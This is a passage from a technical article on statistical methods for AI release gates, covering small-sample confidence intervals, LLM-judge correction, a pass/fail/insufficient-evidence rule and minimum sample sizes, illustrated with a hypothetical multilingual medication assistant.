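Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo disagree about how to compute intervals for paired data. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model of the two versions' correlated results, because the non-Bayesian methods they tried, Wald and bootstrap intervals, fell well short at small sizes. They did not test Bonett–Price. Arawjo tested both Bonett–Price and the Bayesian method, including on very lopsided flips, and found average coverage of 97.9% for Bonett–Price and 97.4% for the Bayesian method. In the worst settings, coverage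 was 91.7% and 89.0%, respectively. The Bayesian method also deteriorated beyond about 125 cases. The difference is modest, and Bonett–Price is much easier to compute and check.

Two languages have separate questions, so a gap limit needs an interval for unpaired data. Arawjo has not validated one. Bowyer and colleagues use Bayesian intervals here and mention an alternative by the statistician Robert Newcombe, which combines the Wilson limits of the two groups:

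gap + √( (*U*₁ − *r*₁)² + (*r*₂ − *L*₂)² )

Here *U*₁ is the upper Wilson limit of the group that may be worse, and *L*₂ is the lower Wilson limit of the reference group. For Bengali against English, the upper limit on the gap is 7.5 points with this formula, compared with 6.1 with the Wald formula.

### Repeated runs and clustered questions

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so evaluators often run each one several times. Five runs of 12 Quechua questions produce 60 results, but these carry much less information than 60 different questions. If *n* questions run *K* times each, the results are worth about

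*nK* / ( 1 + (*K* − 1)ρ )

independent questions. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between questions rather than between runs of the same question. Arawjo measured a median ρ of about 0.75 on real benchmarks. At that value, the 60 Quechua results are worth 15 questions, and no number of extra runs could raise them above 16.

Extra runs do help if the developer only wants to know how the assistant performs on these particular questions. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) gives intervals for that case, with guaranteed coverage for any number of questions and runs. But a release decision concerns the wider universe of questions, so the developer should average each question's runs and treat the averages as *n* scores. The evalstats package includes intervals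 designed for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves their validation to future work.

The same formula applies to questions that share a source, where *K* is the number of questions per source. The practitioner's simulation with shared product records implies a ρ of about 0.33. If the 90 Bengali questions came from 30 medicine leaflets, three from each, then with the same ρ they would give about as much information as 54 independent questions.

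A standard remedy is to enlarge the standard error according to how strongly results within a cluster agree. Bowyer and colleagues found that this does not give correct coverage with little data either. A Bayesian model worked better. It gives each cluster its own success rate, which varies around the overall rate, and estimates the amount of variation from the data. They generated the test data from the same model, so this result is a best case. A simpler option is to write only one question per leaflet.

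### Answers graded by a language model

Expert graders are scarce, so many evaluators use a language model as the judge. None of the formulas above account for the judge's errors. If it misses a third of the failures in Yoruba, adding more Yoruba questions will narrow the interval without correcting the underestimated failure rate.

Prediction-powered inference corrects for this with a small random sample that humans also grade:

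corrected rate = judge's rate on all cases + average of (human − judge) on the human-graded cases

Suppose the judge marks 4% of the 300 Spanish answers as failures. Pharmacists grade a random 50 of the 300 and find one more failure than the judge did in those 50. The correction is 1/50, or 2 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 6%. The interval has to include the uncertainty in both the judge's rate and the correction. The correction usually contributes most of it because it is estimated from only 50 answers.

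Judges' scores still need correction even when they agree closely with human scores. Arawjo demonstrates this with 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six language models also graded the essays, and their averaged scores had what is conventionally called substantial agreement with the human scores. Yet the models' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), because the models were slightly generous on one topic and slightly harsh on another. After correction with 30 human-scored essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

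The same problem could arise with languages instead of topics. A judge may be stricter in English than in Yoruba, so a correction estimated from English answers may not hold for Yoruba. Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels in each condition, and evalstats reports nothing when there are fewer than 15. The human-labeled sample must be random and should not be used to tune the judge.

The correction saves little work in small groups. With *h* human labels among *n* cases, the corrected result is worth about

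*h* / ( 1 − ρ²(1 − *h*/*n*) )

human labels, where ρ now stands for the correlation between judge and human scores. At ρ² = 0.4, which Arawjo considers the minimum for a useful judge, 30 labels among 300 Spanish answers are worth 47. Among the 40 Yoruba answers they are worth 33, and the developer might as well have pharmacists grade the remaining ten.

If the judge and humans agree on every labelled answer, the correction assumes the judge never errs, just as the Wald interval leaves no uncertainty around a perfect score. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary judge errors to the labelled answers, one false positive and one false negative.

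### Gaps and scores that change with sample size

In small samples, the observed gap between the best and worst groups overstates the true gap on average, even when each group's own rate is unbiased. This matters because the gap is the obvious choice for a developer with many languages who may want a single number for fairness. Suppose an assistant truly fails 6% of questions in each of ten languages, and each language is tested with 40 questions. By chance, some languages will have no failures and others five. The expected gap between the highest and lowest observed rates is 11 points, although the true gap is zero. With 400 questions per language, it would still be nearly 4 points.

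Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined this gap and five other summaries of group differences. For some of them, upward bias follows from Jensen's inequality. The average absolute value of a noisy difference is at least the absolute value of its average, because taking absolute values stops positive and negative noise from cancelling. For the best-to-worst gap, they relied on simulation. When they divided 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, all six summaries were too high, and the bias grew with the number of groups. A system can therefore look less fair by language than by age merely because there are more languages than age groups.

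The variance between groups is easier to correct, because its expected value has a simple form:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

Subtracting the last term removes the bias, but a bootstrap interval around the corrected figure fails badly because resampling adds a second round of noise. In simulations with 100 groups of equal true performance, the nominal 95% interval never contained the true value. Subtracting the noise from both rounds raised coverage to more than 99% in this case, and to between 93% and 95% when the groups' true performance differed.

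Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict high incomes from census data and compared its sensitivity across racial and age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities, but the corrected intervals included zero. The evidence for a disparity was therefore much weaker than it had seemed, although an interval that includes zero does not show equal treatment. In Adu Bonsu's audit, the largest estimated problem was among heart patients aged 80 or over, but that subgroup had too few patients to support the finding.

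A gate can avoid most of this by comparing each language with a reference chosen in advance, such as English, instead of comparing the languages with the highest and lowest results.

Other scores also change with sample size, but because they can take only a few values when there are few cases. With 12 cases, for example, accuracy moves in steps of 8.3 percentage points. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) covers 21 such metrics, all calculated from the counts of true and false positives and negatives, and shows that one extra case can noticeably shift their distribution.

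Some metrics can also be undefined. Sensitivity, for example, has no value when a sample contains no sick patients, which happens in 28% of samples of 12 patients if one patient in ten is sick. Dropping such samples or scoring them as zero changes the average. Briscoe and colleagues drew repeated samples of 5 to 150 people from larger groups and found significant distortion below 50 cases and almost none near 100.

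A plain failure rate is still correct on average at any sample size, and only its spread changes. The problem is comparing a group of 12 with a group of 1,200 as if their scores had the same distribution. Briscoe and colleagues propose asking how often a sample of the small group's size would produce that group's score if the true rates were the same as the reference group's. They also propose smoothing a small group's counts with those of other groups, a form of partial pooling.

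The F1 score combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with sensitivity. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 contain the true score too rarely. Their Bayesian alternative adds one to each of the four counts, draws thousands of plausible sets of true rates, computes F1 for each set, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

### Which method to use

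| Data | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail answers, for the gate's verdict | One-sided Clopper–Pearson bound | It guarantees the 5% cap on false passes at every sample size |
| Pass/fail answers, for a published estimate | Wilson interval | Its coverage is close to 95% and it is narrower |
| Continuous or rubric scores | Logit-t interval | It kept its coverage on skewed scores in Arawjo's simulations |
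| Two versions on the same pass/fail questions | Bonett–Price interval | It keeps a width when no answers flip |
| Two groups with separate pass/fail questions | Newcombe interval | It builds on Wilson limits, so it also works near zero |
| Several runs of each question | Average each question's runs, then use logit-t | The number of questions limits the information |
| Questions in clusters | Bayesian model with a rate for each cluster | Only this method had correct coverage in Bowyer and colleagues' small tests |
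| Scores from a language-model judge | Prediction-powered inference, with human labels in every subgroup | The judge's errors may differ between groups |
| F1 and similar ratios | Bayesian interval from the four counts | Bootstrap intervals are too narrow |
| Spread across many groups | Variance corrected for sampling noise | The best-to-worst gap is too large in small samples |

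## The three-outcome rule: pass, fail or insufficient evidence

A gate with only two verdicts must either pass or fail Bengali, where 6 of 90 answers failed. Under "hold unless shown safe", Bengali gets the same verdict as Polish, even though the Polish answers need repair and Bengali mainly needs more test cases. A third verdict, insufficient evidence, distinguishes the two cases.

Let *T* be the threshold, and let *L* and *U* be the one-sided 95% lower and upper bounds on a group's true failure rate. The rule is:

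- Pass if *U* < *T*
- Fail if *L* > *T*
- Insufficient evidence if *L* ≤ *T* ≤ *U*

For scores that count successes, the first two conditions swap. The two bounds form a 90% interval, so a group passes or fails only if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. This amounts to testing both default hypotheses at once. A pass means rejecting the hypothesis that the true failure rate is 10% or more, and a fail means rejecting the hypothesis that it is 10% or less. The outcome is "insufficient evidence" when the data reject neither.

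Clopper–Pearson bounds give these verdicts for the medication assistant:

| Language | Failures | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60 of 1,200 | 4.0% | 6.2% | Pass |
| Spanish | 18 of 300 | 3.9% | 8.8% | Pass |
| Polish | 27 of 150 | 13.0% | 24.0% | Fail |
| Bengali | 6 of 90 | 2.9% | 12.7% | Insufficient evidence |
| Yoruba | 1 of 40 | 0.1% | 11.3% | Insufficient evidence |
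| Quechua | 0 of 12 | 0.0% | 22.1% | Insufficient evidence |

The third verdict leaves the developer's original condition for a pass unchanged, so it does not make the gate more lenient. It only divides the languages that did not pass into those with a demonstrated problem and those without enough data.

Yoruba and Quechua have lower observed failure rates than English but weaker verdicts, because the verdict depends on which true failure rates the data can rule out. Twelve correct answers cannot rule out a true failure rate of 20%.

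### How often each verdict occurs

With 40 cases, a language passes only with no failures and fails with 8 or more. Anything from 1 to 7 is insufficient evidence. With 300 cases, it passes with 21 failures or fewer and fails with 40 or more. The binomial formula then gives the probability of each verdict:

| True failure rate | 40 cases: pass | 40: insufficient | 40: fail | 300 cases: pass | 300: insufficient | 300: fail |
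|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44.6% | 55.4% | <0.1% | >99.9% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 5% | 12.9% | 87.1% | <0.1% | 95.1% | 4.9% | <0.1% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 94.3% | 4.2% | 4.6% | 91.6% | 3.8% |
| 15% | 0.2% | 75.4% | 24.4% | <0.1% | 18.8% | 81.2% |

The three-outcome rule limits the chance of passing a bad assistant and the chance of failing a good one to 5% each, which no pass/fail gate can do at these sample sizes. A pass/fail gate that allows up to 2 failures in 40, as in the earlier example, passes the bad assistant (15% failure rate) in 4.9% of tests and fails the good one (5% failure rate) in 32.3%. The three-outcome rule passes the bad assistant in 0.2% of tests and fails the good one in less than 0.1%, but it returns "insufficient evidence" in 87% of tests of the good assistant and 75% of tests of the bad one.

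With 40 cases, insufficient evidence is the normal result. Even an assistant that fails only 2% of questions passes less than half the time. A developer who tests 40 cases per language should expect to spend most of the follow-up meeting on languages that neither passed nor failed.

More cases help the rule decide on assistants that are clearly good or clearly bad, but not on one whose true rate is exactly at the 10% threshold. For such an assistant, the rule returns insufficient evidence more than 90% of the time at both sample sizes. This is the correct result, because no test can show that the assistant is above or below the threshold. More cases do narrow the range of true rates around 10% that the rule usually leaves undecided.

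With 12 cases, the rule is lopsided. Quechua can fail, with four or more failures, but it cannot pass even with a perfect score.

The confidence level is another choice to fix in advance. Many tools use a two-sided 95% interval, which caps the chance of each type of error at 2.5%. With 300 cases, a language would then pass with 19 or fewer failures and fail with 42 or more, so the undecided range would grow from 18 possible counts to 22.

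### Guard bands in metrology

Metrologists, who study measurement, have dealt with the same problem for much longer. A laboratory that checks whether the mercury in a water sample exceeds the legal limit also compares a noisy measurement with a fixed threshold. The standard reference is JCGM (2012), a guide by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology on how to account for measurement uncertainty when deciding whether an item meets its specification.

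The simplest rule in the guide, simple acceptance, compares the measured value with the limit and ignores uncertainty. If the value is very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50%. A guard band moves the cut-off for the measured value away from the limit to reduce either wrong acceptances or wrong rejections. Guarded acceptance reduces wrong acceptances by using a cut-off stricter than the limit. A common guard band is twice the standard uncertainty (metrology's counterpart of the standard error), which keeps the chance that an accepted item breaches the limit at or below 2.3%.

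Guarded rejection makes the cut-off more lenient than the limit, for cases where a false accusation is the worse error. In the guide's example, a police radar has a relative standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only at a measured speed of about 107 km/h or more.

The three-outcome rule uses both guard bands at once. With 300 cases, the 10% threshold corresponds to 30 failures, and the cut-offs are 21 and 40 failures, each about 3 percentage points from the threshold. With 40 cases, the threshold corresponds to 4 failures and the cut-off for a pass is zero, so the lower guard band covers every acceptable result except a perfect score.

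JCGM's guidance covers only rules with two verdicts, although one of its diagrams labels an interval that crosses the limit "Conformity cannot be decided". *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association for laboratory accreditation, describes a scheme with four verdicts: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. When the interval crosses the limit, the result is a conditional pass if the measured value is within the limit and a conditional fail if it is outside.

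Bengali, Yoruba and Quechua would all receive a conditional pass under this scheme, because their observed failure rates are below 10%. A language with 5 failures in 40 would receive a conditional fail. The extra distinction is easy to report, but the label is risky in a release meeting because people may soon drop the word "conditional" and treat Quechua as having passed on the basis of only twelve questions.

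ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the decision rule before measuring, because a result that passes with one guard band can fail with a larger one. The customer specifies the rule and bears the risk of a wrong decision. In AI releases, the developer usually chooses the rule, but users bear much of the risk.

Some regulators avoid guard bands that vary with each laboratory's precision. ILAC cites the World Anti-Doping Agency, which adds the same guard band to its limit for every laboratory, based on the largest uncertainty it accepts. JCGM describes a practice for verifying measuring instruments that allows simple acceptance, which uses no guard band, but only if the expanded uncertainty (twice the standard uncertainty) is at most a third of the permitted error. Both approaches require a minimum precision, which a dozen test cases could not provide.

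An undecided result is still informative, and JCGM recommends expressing that information as a conformance probability, the probability that the item meets its specification given the measurement and any prior knowledge. For example, a motor oil whose viscosity must lie between 12.5 and 16.3 mm²/s has a conformance probability of 66% if it is measured at 13.6 mm²/s with a standard uncertainty of 1.8 mm²/s.

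The same calculation works for the medication assistant. With a flat prior, the probability that the true failure rate is below 10% is 82% for Bengali, 93% for Yoruba and 75% for Quechua. These figures help rank the undecided languages, but they depend on the prior, especially for the smallest group. With the same data, switching to the Jeffreys prior raises the Quechua figure to 89%.

### Go, consider and stop in drug trials

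Early drug trials use a similar rule with the verdicts "go", "consider" and "stop". Lalonde and colleagues proposed a version in 2007, and Frewer and colleagues developed it further in 2016. The rule compares the estimated effect with both the smallest effect worth pursuing and the effect the sponsor hopes for.

A release gate could use the second value to decide where more testing is worthwhile. Suppose the medication developer set a target failure rate of 5% alongside the 10% limit. Bengali's interval of 2.9% to 12.7% includes the target, so a larger test might well show that the assistant performs well in Bengali. A language with 12 failures in 90 cases would also be undecided at the 10% limit, but its lower bound of 7.9% would rule out the target. For that language, the developer would do better to improve the answers before paying for more test questions.

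### RISED: the interval rule in clinical AI

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to models that predict patients' risks. Its open-source software returns pass if the whole 95% interval is on the acceptable side of the limit, fail if the whole interval is on the other side, and inconclusive otherwise. The software computes the intervals using a bootstrap that corrects for bias and skew.

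One test concerns subgroups defined by attributes such as age, sex and race. It uses the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher risk score than a random patient without it. The gap between the best and worst subgroups may be at most 0.05. Two other tests measure how many decisions change. In one, the software makes slight changes to the input data that should not affect the decision, such as added noise, and in the other it moves the cut-off for classifying a patient as high-risk. The results for one synthetic and six real cohorts were:

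| Cohort | Test cases | AUC gap (95% interval) | AUC gap verdict | Altered inputs | Moved cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patients | 2,000 | 0.059 (0.042 to 0.066) | Inconclusive | Fail | Fail |
| Heart disease, 1989 | 61 | 0.118 (no interval) | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Fail |
| Hospital readmissions, 1999–2008 | 19,899 | 0.262 (0.110 to 0.346) | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| US health interviews, 2024 | 1,950 | 0.328 (0.248 to 0.718) | Fail | Pass | Fail |
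| US health interviews, 2023 | 5,423 | 0.183 (0.113 to 0.240) | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| US health examinations, 2021–2023 | 820 | 0.075 (0.037 to 0.141) | Inconclusive | Pass | Inconclusive |
| US telephone survey, 2024 | 8,978 | 0.233 (0.164 to 0.272) | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The interval rule affects the verdicts on the synthetic patients. Under this rule, the main model's gap of 0.059 was inconclusive. Bellibatlu and colleagues also tested two other types of model on these patients using point estimates alone, and one of them, a logistic regression, failed with a smaller gap of 0.056.

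With 61 test patients in the 1989 heart disease data, the bootstrap could not produce a stable interval for the gap, so the software sensibly reported no interval and returned "inconclusive."

No cohort passed the subgroup test, and using the best-to-worst gap as the measure may be part of the reason. When groups are small, sampling noise inflates both the gap and its bootstrap interval, so it is harder to pass and a fail is less reliable evidence of a real difference. In the health examination data, the widest uncertainty came from groups of about 49 and 75 people.

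Under RISED's rules, the software reports results for subgroups with fewer than 30 patients, but these do not count toward pass or fail. The published 2024 interview result departs from this rule because its gap of 0.328 includes groups of about 14 and 26 people. At that survey's overall heart disease rate of 7.5%, a group of 14 would contain about one person with the condition, so its AUC is almost meaningless. Without the two groups, the gap falls to 0.221, which is still a clear fail.

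Excluding tiny groups prevents a noisy estimate from deciding the verdict, but it also lets a model pass without being judged on those groups. In the medication example, Quechua would drop out of the gate. Recording "insufficient evidence" for such a group keeps it on the list of issues somebody has to resolve.

RISED applies the interval rule to only three of its eight release criteria. One of the other five limits calibration error, the gap between predicted risks and observed rates, to at most 0.10 in any subgroup. Among about 114 Asian patients in the synthetic test set, the error was 0.097, and the criterion passed. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe this value as within sampling noise of the limit. Under the three-outcome rule, the result would be insufficient evidence.

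### NVIDIA's gate: a third verdict for missing data

NVIDIA's release gate also has three verdicts, but it uses the third much less. For each benchmark, it compares the measured loss with the permitted loss. The benchmark passes if the loss is within the limit and breaches if it is not. The software calculates a 95% interval for the difference, but the documented conditions for each verdict do not refer to it.

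The manual's verdict table reserves "insufficient evidence" for benchmarks with fewer than 10 paired questions or no question-by-question results. With 10 or more pairs, the point difference determines the verdict. However, another passage suggests that a breach on a small sample counts as insufficient evidence.

If the old and new versions get the same number of questions right on a benchmark of 11 paired questions, the measured loss is zero and the benchmark passes, even with a permitted loss of one percentage point. But if no answers changed between right and wrong, the Bonett–Price upper bound on the loss is 17.9 points. A new version that truly breaks one answer in ten and fixes none would have a 31% chance (0.9^11) of breaking none of the 11 answers and passing.

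The gate also blocks good versions. A net loss of one answer in 11 lowers the score by 9.1 percentage points, far more than any limit in the manual's examples for accuracy scores. If 4% of answers flip, with either direction equally likely, the two versions are equally good, but the new one will show a net loss of at least one answer in 17% of tests. With only 11 questions, the gate will therefore often pass bad versions and block good ones, and it will report each result as a definite pass or fail.

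With thousands of questions, the point difference is close to the true one, so the design does little harm. A developer who used the same gate for each language would have a serious problem, because 40 Yoruba questions exceed the minimum of 10, but the point difference on them could be far from the true one.

### A rule that is strict in only one direction

*Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R, 2026) reports twenty tests on Laya, a small network that reads a text and chooses among written options. Most of the tests that compare a measurement with a limit use an asymmetric rule. The model passes if the whole 95% interval is on the safe side of the limit and fails if the point estimate is on the wrong side. The result is inconclusive only if the point estimate is acceptable but the interval crosses the limit.

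The asymmetric rule protects against false passes as well as the full rule does, but it produces more false fails. An assistant that truly fails 8% of Yoruba questions meets the 10% requirement. In a test of 40 questions, it would have 5 or more failures, and so fail under the asymmetric rule, 21% of the time. Under the full rule, which requires at least 8 failures for a fail, it would fail 1.3% of the time.

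The asymmetry made no difference to the published interval tests. Whenever a model failed one, the whole interval was on the wrong side of the limit, so the result under the full rule would also have been a fail. With a few dozen cases per group instead of hundreds, the two rules would often give different results.

Whether the asymmetry matters in practice depends on what the team does after a fail. If "fail" and "insufficient evidence" both just keep a language out of the release, users notice no difference. But a team that reads "fail" as proof of a defect may spend weeks looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

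The four versions differ in which errors they control:

| Version | Pass | Fail | Third verdict | Errors controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | Whole interval safe | Whole interval unsafe | Interval crosses the limit | Both |
| RISED, main measures | Whole interval safe | Whole interval unsafe | Interval crosses the limit or is unavailable | Both, if the bootstrap is accurate |
| Khan and colleagues, most interval tests | Whole interval safe | Point estimate unsafe | Point estimate safe, interval crosses | False passes only |
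| NVIDIA | Point difference within the limit | Point difference beyond the limit | Fewer than 10 pairs, or missing results | Neither |

### How fragile are verdicts near the threshold?

A verdict based on a point estimate can change for trivial reasons when the estimate is close to the limit. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, measured this by repeating fairness audits with the same models, records, decision cut-offs and audit code. They changed only how the computer ran the model. The models predicted income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission, and an audit passed if the gap between groups was at most 0.05.

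Changes that affected only the arithmetic, such as how the processor rounds numbers before multiplying them, altered a few individual decisions but none of the verdicts in the planned analyses. When Zhang and Chu later weighted the census records to represent the population, one gap moved from 0.04999 to 0.0501 on one processor and 0.0503 on another, which changed the audit's verdict from pass to fail.

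Other changes were the kind that companies make to run models more cheaply, such as storing numbers at lower precision or switching to different serving software. Zhang and Chu divided the pass/fail verdicts according to whether the original 95% interval for the gap included 0.05:

| Models | Interval included the limit | Interval excluded the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter language model and two smaller models | 6 of 17 verdicts changed | 0 of 43 changed |
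| 24-billion-parameter language model | 2 of 5 changed | 0 of 15 changed |

The three-outcome rule would have returned "insufficient evidence" for every verdict that changed. In one case, the audit compared the shares of men and women that the larger language model classified as employed. At full precision, the gap was 0.0567, with an interval from 0.043 to 0.070, and the model failed. At 8-bit precision, the gap was 0.0417 and the model passed. But the 8-bit model also classified 54% of people as employed, up from 45% at full precision. When Zhang and Chu held that share constant, the gap rose to 0.0541 and the model failed again.

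Zhang and Chu chose the split in the first row after seeing the results. They fixed it in advance for the larger model, but both changes there came from one audit. All six verdicts that changed are also among the 17 closest to the limit, so we cannot tell from these data whether the interval predicts fragility better than distance from the limit alone.

These counts leave out some exceptions. With a different decision cut-off, 8-bit serving changed a fail to a pass even though the original interval, 0.065 to 0.081, did not include the limit. An interval accounts only for chance in the choice of test cases, not for changes to the system, so the developer should test the exact configuration that users will get.

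Under the three-outcome rule, one regraded answer can still turn a pass into insufficient evidence, as when a Yoruba test goes from no failures to one. But a single answer can never turn a pass into a fail, as it can under simple acceptance. Going from pass to fail takes at least 8 regraded answers in a test of 40 and at least 19 in a test of 300.

A developer can show which verdicts are borderline by reporting how far the threshold could move before each verdict changed. Khan and colleagues do this for every test with an adjustable threshold. One test passed with a tolerance of 5 points but would not have passed with a tolerance below 4.9, so they advise readers to treat that pass as unsettled. For the medication assistant, the bounds already show this. Spanish passes at any threshold above 8.8%, and Polish fails at any threshold below 13.0%.

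### The objection that a third verdict avoids the decision

One objection is that "insufficient evidence" lets people avoid deciding. A product team that dislikes a fail can ask for another round of testing, and so can a reviewer who fears blame for a pass. If nobody has said what happens in the meantime, the assistant stays live in languages where it has already launched, however weak the evidence, and remains unavailable in languages awaiting launch.

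The objection is right about a verdict with no stated consequence, but it is less persuasive as an argument for returning to only pass and fail. A two-verdict rule would still require a decision about Bengali based on the same 90 cases, and it would hide that the data were inconclusive. The verdict describes the evidence, so the team must still choose an action in a separate release decision.

So the plan needs to state, before the test, how the release will handle a language until its undecided result is resolved. Anti-doping and food laboratories have long set the next step in advance. In one of JCGM's examples, a livestock sample that exceeds the cut-off for the steroid nandrolone counts as suspect, and the laboratory follows up with a confirmation procedure.

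Neither of the AI tools sets a deadline for resolving an inconclusive verdict. In its default strict mode, NVIDIA's software returns an error code for both inconclusive and no-go verdicts, so an automated release script can stop in either case. The manual then recommends a larger sample or additional measures. RISED treats an inconclusive verdict as a sign that the test set is too small, but Bellibatlu and colleagues note that even a fail blocks deployment only if the organisation treats it as binding.

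How the gate treats undecided languages also affects how much a developer tests. If they are released, the gate works like "release unless shown harmful" and rewards small tests. Holding them back gives the developer a reason to collect the missing cases.

A deadline prevents a developer from abusing the "insufficient evidence" outcome by keeping a language "under evaluation" for years. For Bengali, the plan might name who is responsible for collecting more cases, when the final verdict is due, and what happens if the result is still undecided. That action could be anything from a restricted launch to a refusal, but the developer has to choose it before knowing which languages will need it.

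## Working out a minimum sample size

Before the developer can commission more Bengali questions, somebody has to decide how many. The answer depends on what the test should achieve:

| Aim of the Bengali test | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Make a pass possible at all | 29 |
| Reach a fail 80% of the time if the true failure rate is 20% | about 80 |
| Estimate a failure rate near 6% to within 5 points either way | 95 |
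| Reach a pass 80% of the time if the true failure rate is 5% | 179 |
| Reach a pass 80% of the time if the true failure rate is 6.7% | about 445 |

A fixed rule such as 30 cases per group barely meets the first aim and meets none of the others. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley finds that many studies testing medical prediction models on new patients are too small to give reliable answers. Riley recommends calculating the sample size for the specific model and setting instead of using a rule of thumb.

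### Cases for a chosen precision

The simplest calculation starts from the width of the interval. A two-sided 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, so rearranging the standard error formula gives the number of cases for a chosen full width *W*:

*n* = *p*(1 − *p*) × ( 2 × 1.96 / *W* )²

The true rate *p* has to be guessed, because the test has not been run yet. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to accuracy and similar measures, and suggests a width of 10 percentage points or less. A width of 10 points requires 385 cases if the rate is near 50%, where the requirement is largest, and 87 if it is near 6%. The formula assumes a Wald interval, so it slightly underestimates the number of cases needed at low rates. A Wilson interval around 6% needs 95 cases to be that narrow.

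Aiming for precision can be unsuitable for a gate, though it is sensible for a published estimate, because the formula doesn't include the threshold. If the threshold is 10%, an interval from 2% to 12% meets the suggested width but doesn't show whether the true rate is above or below the threshold.

Under the rule in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, a system passes if its observed failure rate is below the threshold by more than half the interval's width. Suppose the developer takes the 6.7% observed for Bengali as the true rate and chooses a half-width of 3.3 points, so that the interval just reaches the 10% threshold. The formula gives 216 cases. But passing then requires an observed rate below 6.7%, and an assistant with a true failure rate of 6.7% will achieve that only about half the time.

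### The smallest sample that can pass

The equation for the exact bound after no failures also shows how many cases it takes before a perfect score is enough for a pass at a threshold *T*:

(1 − *T*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *T*)

For a threshold of 10%, the right-hand side is 28.4, so the smallest sample that can pass is 29. The developer could therefore have known, before anyone wrote the Quechua questions, that twelve would be too few.

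Allowing some failures takes more cases. With one failure allowed, the condition is that an assistant at the threshold has at most a 5% chance of zero or one failures:

0.9ⁿ + *n* × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest *n* that satisfies this is 46. Allowing two failures raises the minimum to 61, and allowing six raises it to 116, so the six Bengali failures would have been acceptable if the test had been planned with 116 questions instead of 90.

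Factories call the number of failures allowed the acceptance number. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* defines a sampling plan by just two numbers, the sample size and the acceptance number. These plans all keep the chance of a false pass at or below 5%, but they differ greatly in how they treat good assistants:

| Cases | Failures allowed | Passes at a true rate of 10% | At 6.7% | At 5% | At 2% |
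|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 14% | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 18% | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 22% | 41% | 88% |
| 89 | 4 | 5.0% | 28% | 54% | 97% |
| 179 | 11 | 4.9% | 47% | 81% | >99.9% |

The 29-case plan is the smallest that any assistant can pass, but an assistant that fails only one question in fifty has a 44% chance of not passing. A single grading mistake is also enough to prevent a pass.

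Adding cases does not always help. The 40 Yoruba questions allow no failures, just as 29 would, because the acceptance number does not rise to one until 46. An assistant with a true failure rate of 2% passes 40 questions 45% of the time, compared with 56% for 29. The extra eleven questions reduce false passes from 4.7% to 1.5%, but 29 questions already met the developer's 5% limit. A developer who can collect 40 questions would do better to find six more, or to plan for 29 from the start.

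### When the threshold is very low

By the rule of three, the smallest sample for a low threshold *T* is roughly 3/*T*, so a threshold ten times lower requires ten times as many cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes letting software process financial documents automatically only if the upper bound on the rate of each kind of critical error is below a limit the workflow's owner has chosen. A limit of one error in a thousand requires about 2,995 critical items with no errors.

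*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety benchmarks, which test whether a model gives harmful answers to adversarial prompts. A gate that requires 299 clean answers out of 299 would pass a model with a 1% harm rate less than 5% of the time. A well-known benchmark with 520 prompts is large enough for this test.

Kaur also sets a stronger requirement, that a clean result is persuasive only if a good system would produce it much more often than a bad one. Favouring a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of ten takes 458 clean answers, because a system at 0.5% would often produce a harmful answer too. The medication assistant's twelve perfect Quechua answers have a probability of 54% if its true failure rate is 5% and 28% if it is 10%, so they favour the lower rate by a factor of less than two. A factor of ten would take 43 perfect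 answers.

For very rare harms, adding prompts becomes impractical. If the original harm rate is below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 clean answers cannot favour a halved rate by a factor of two. Kaur proposes a test that separates safe from unsafe systems more sharply. If a skilled attacker would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack favours the safe hypothesis by a factor of nine. With an ordinary benchmark and an original harm rate of one in a thousand, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to favour a halved rate by the same factor. The attacker's success rates here are illustrative, and the rate against safe models is hard to know in practice.

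### Power to pass

The power to pass is the probability that a system with a stated good true performance gets the verdict pass. For more than a few dozen cases, a formula replaces the search through binomial tables. Let *p*₀ be the threshold and *p*₁ the good true rate. To pass, the observed rate must be about 1.645 standard errors below *p*₀, with the standard error calculated at *p*₀. An assistant whose true rate is *p*₁ will have an observed rate no more than 0.842 standard errors above *p*₁ in 80% of tests, with the standard error calculated at *p*₁. The sample is large enough when the two limits meet:

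*n* = [ ( 1.645 × √( *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) ) + 0.842 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ) ) / ( *p*₀ − *p*₁ ) ]²

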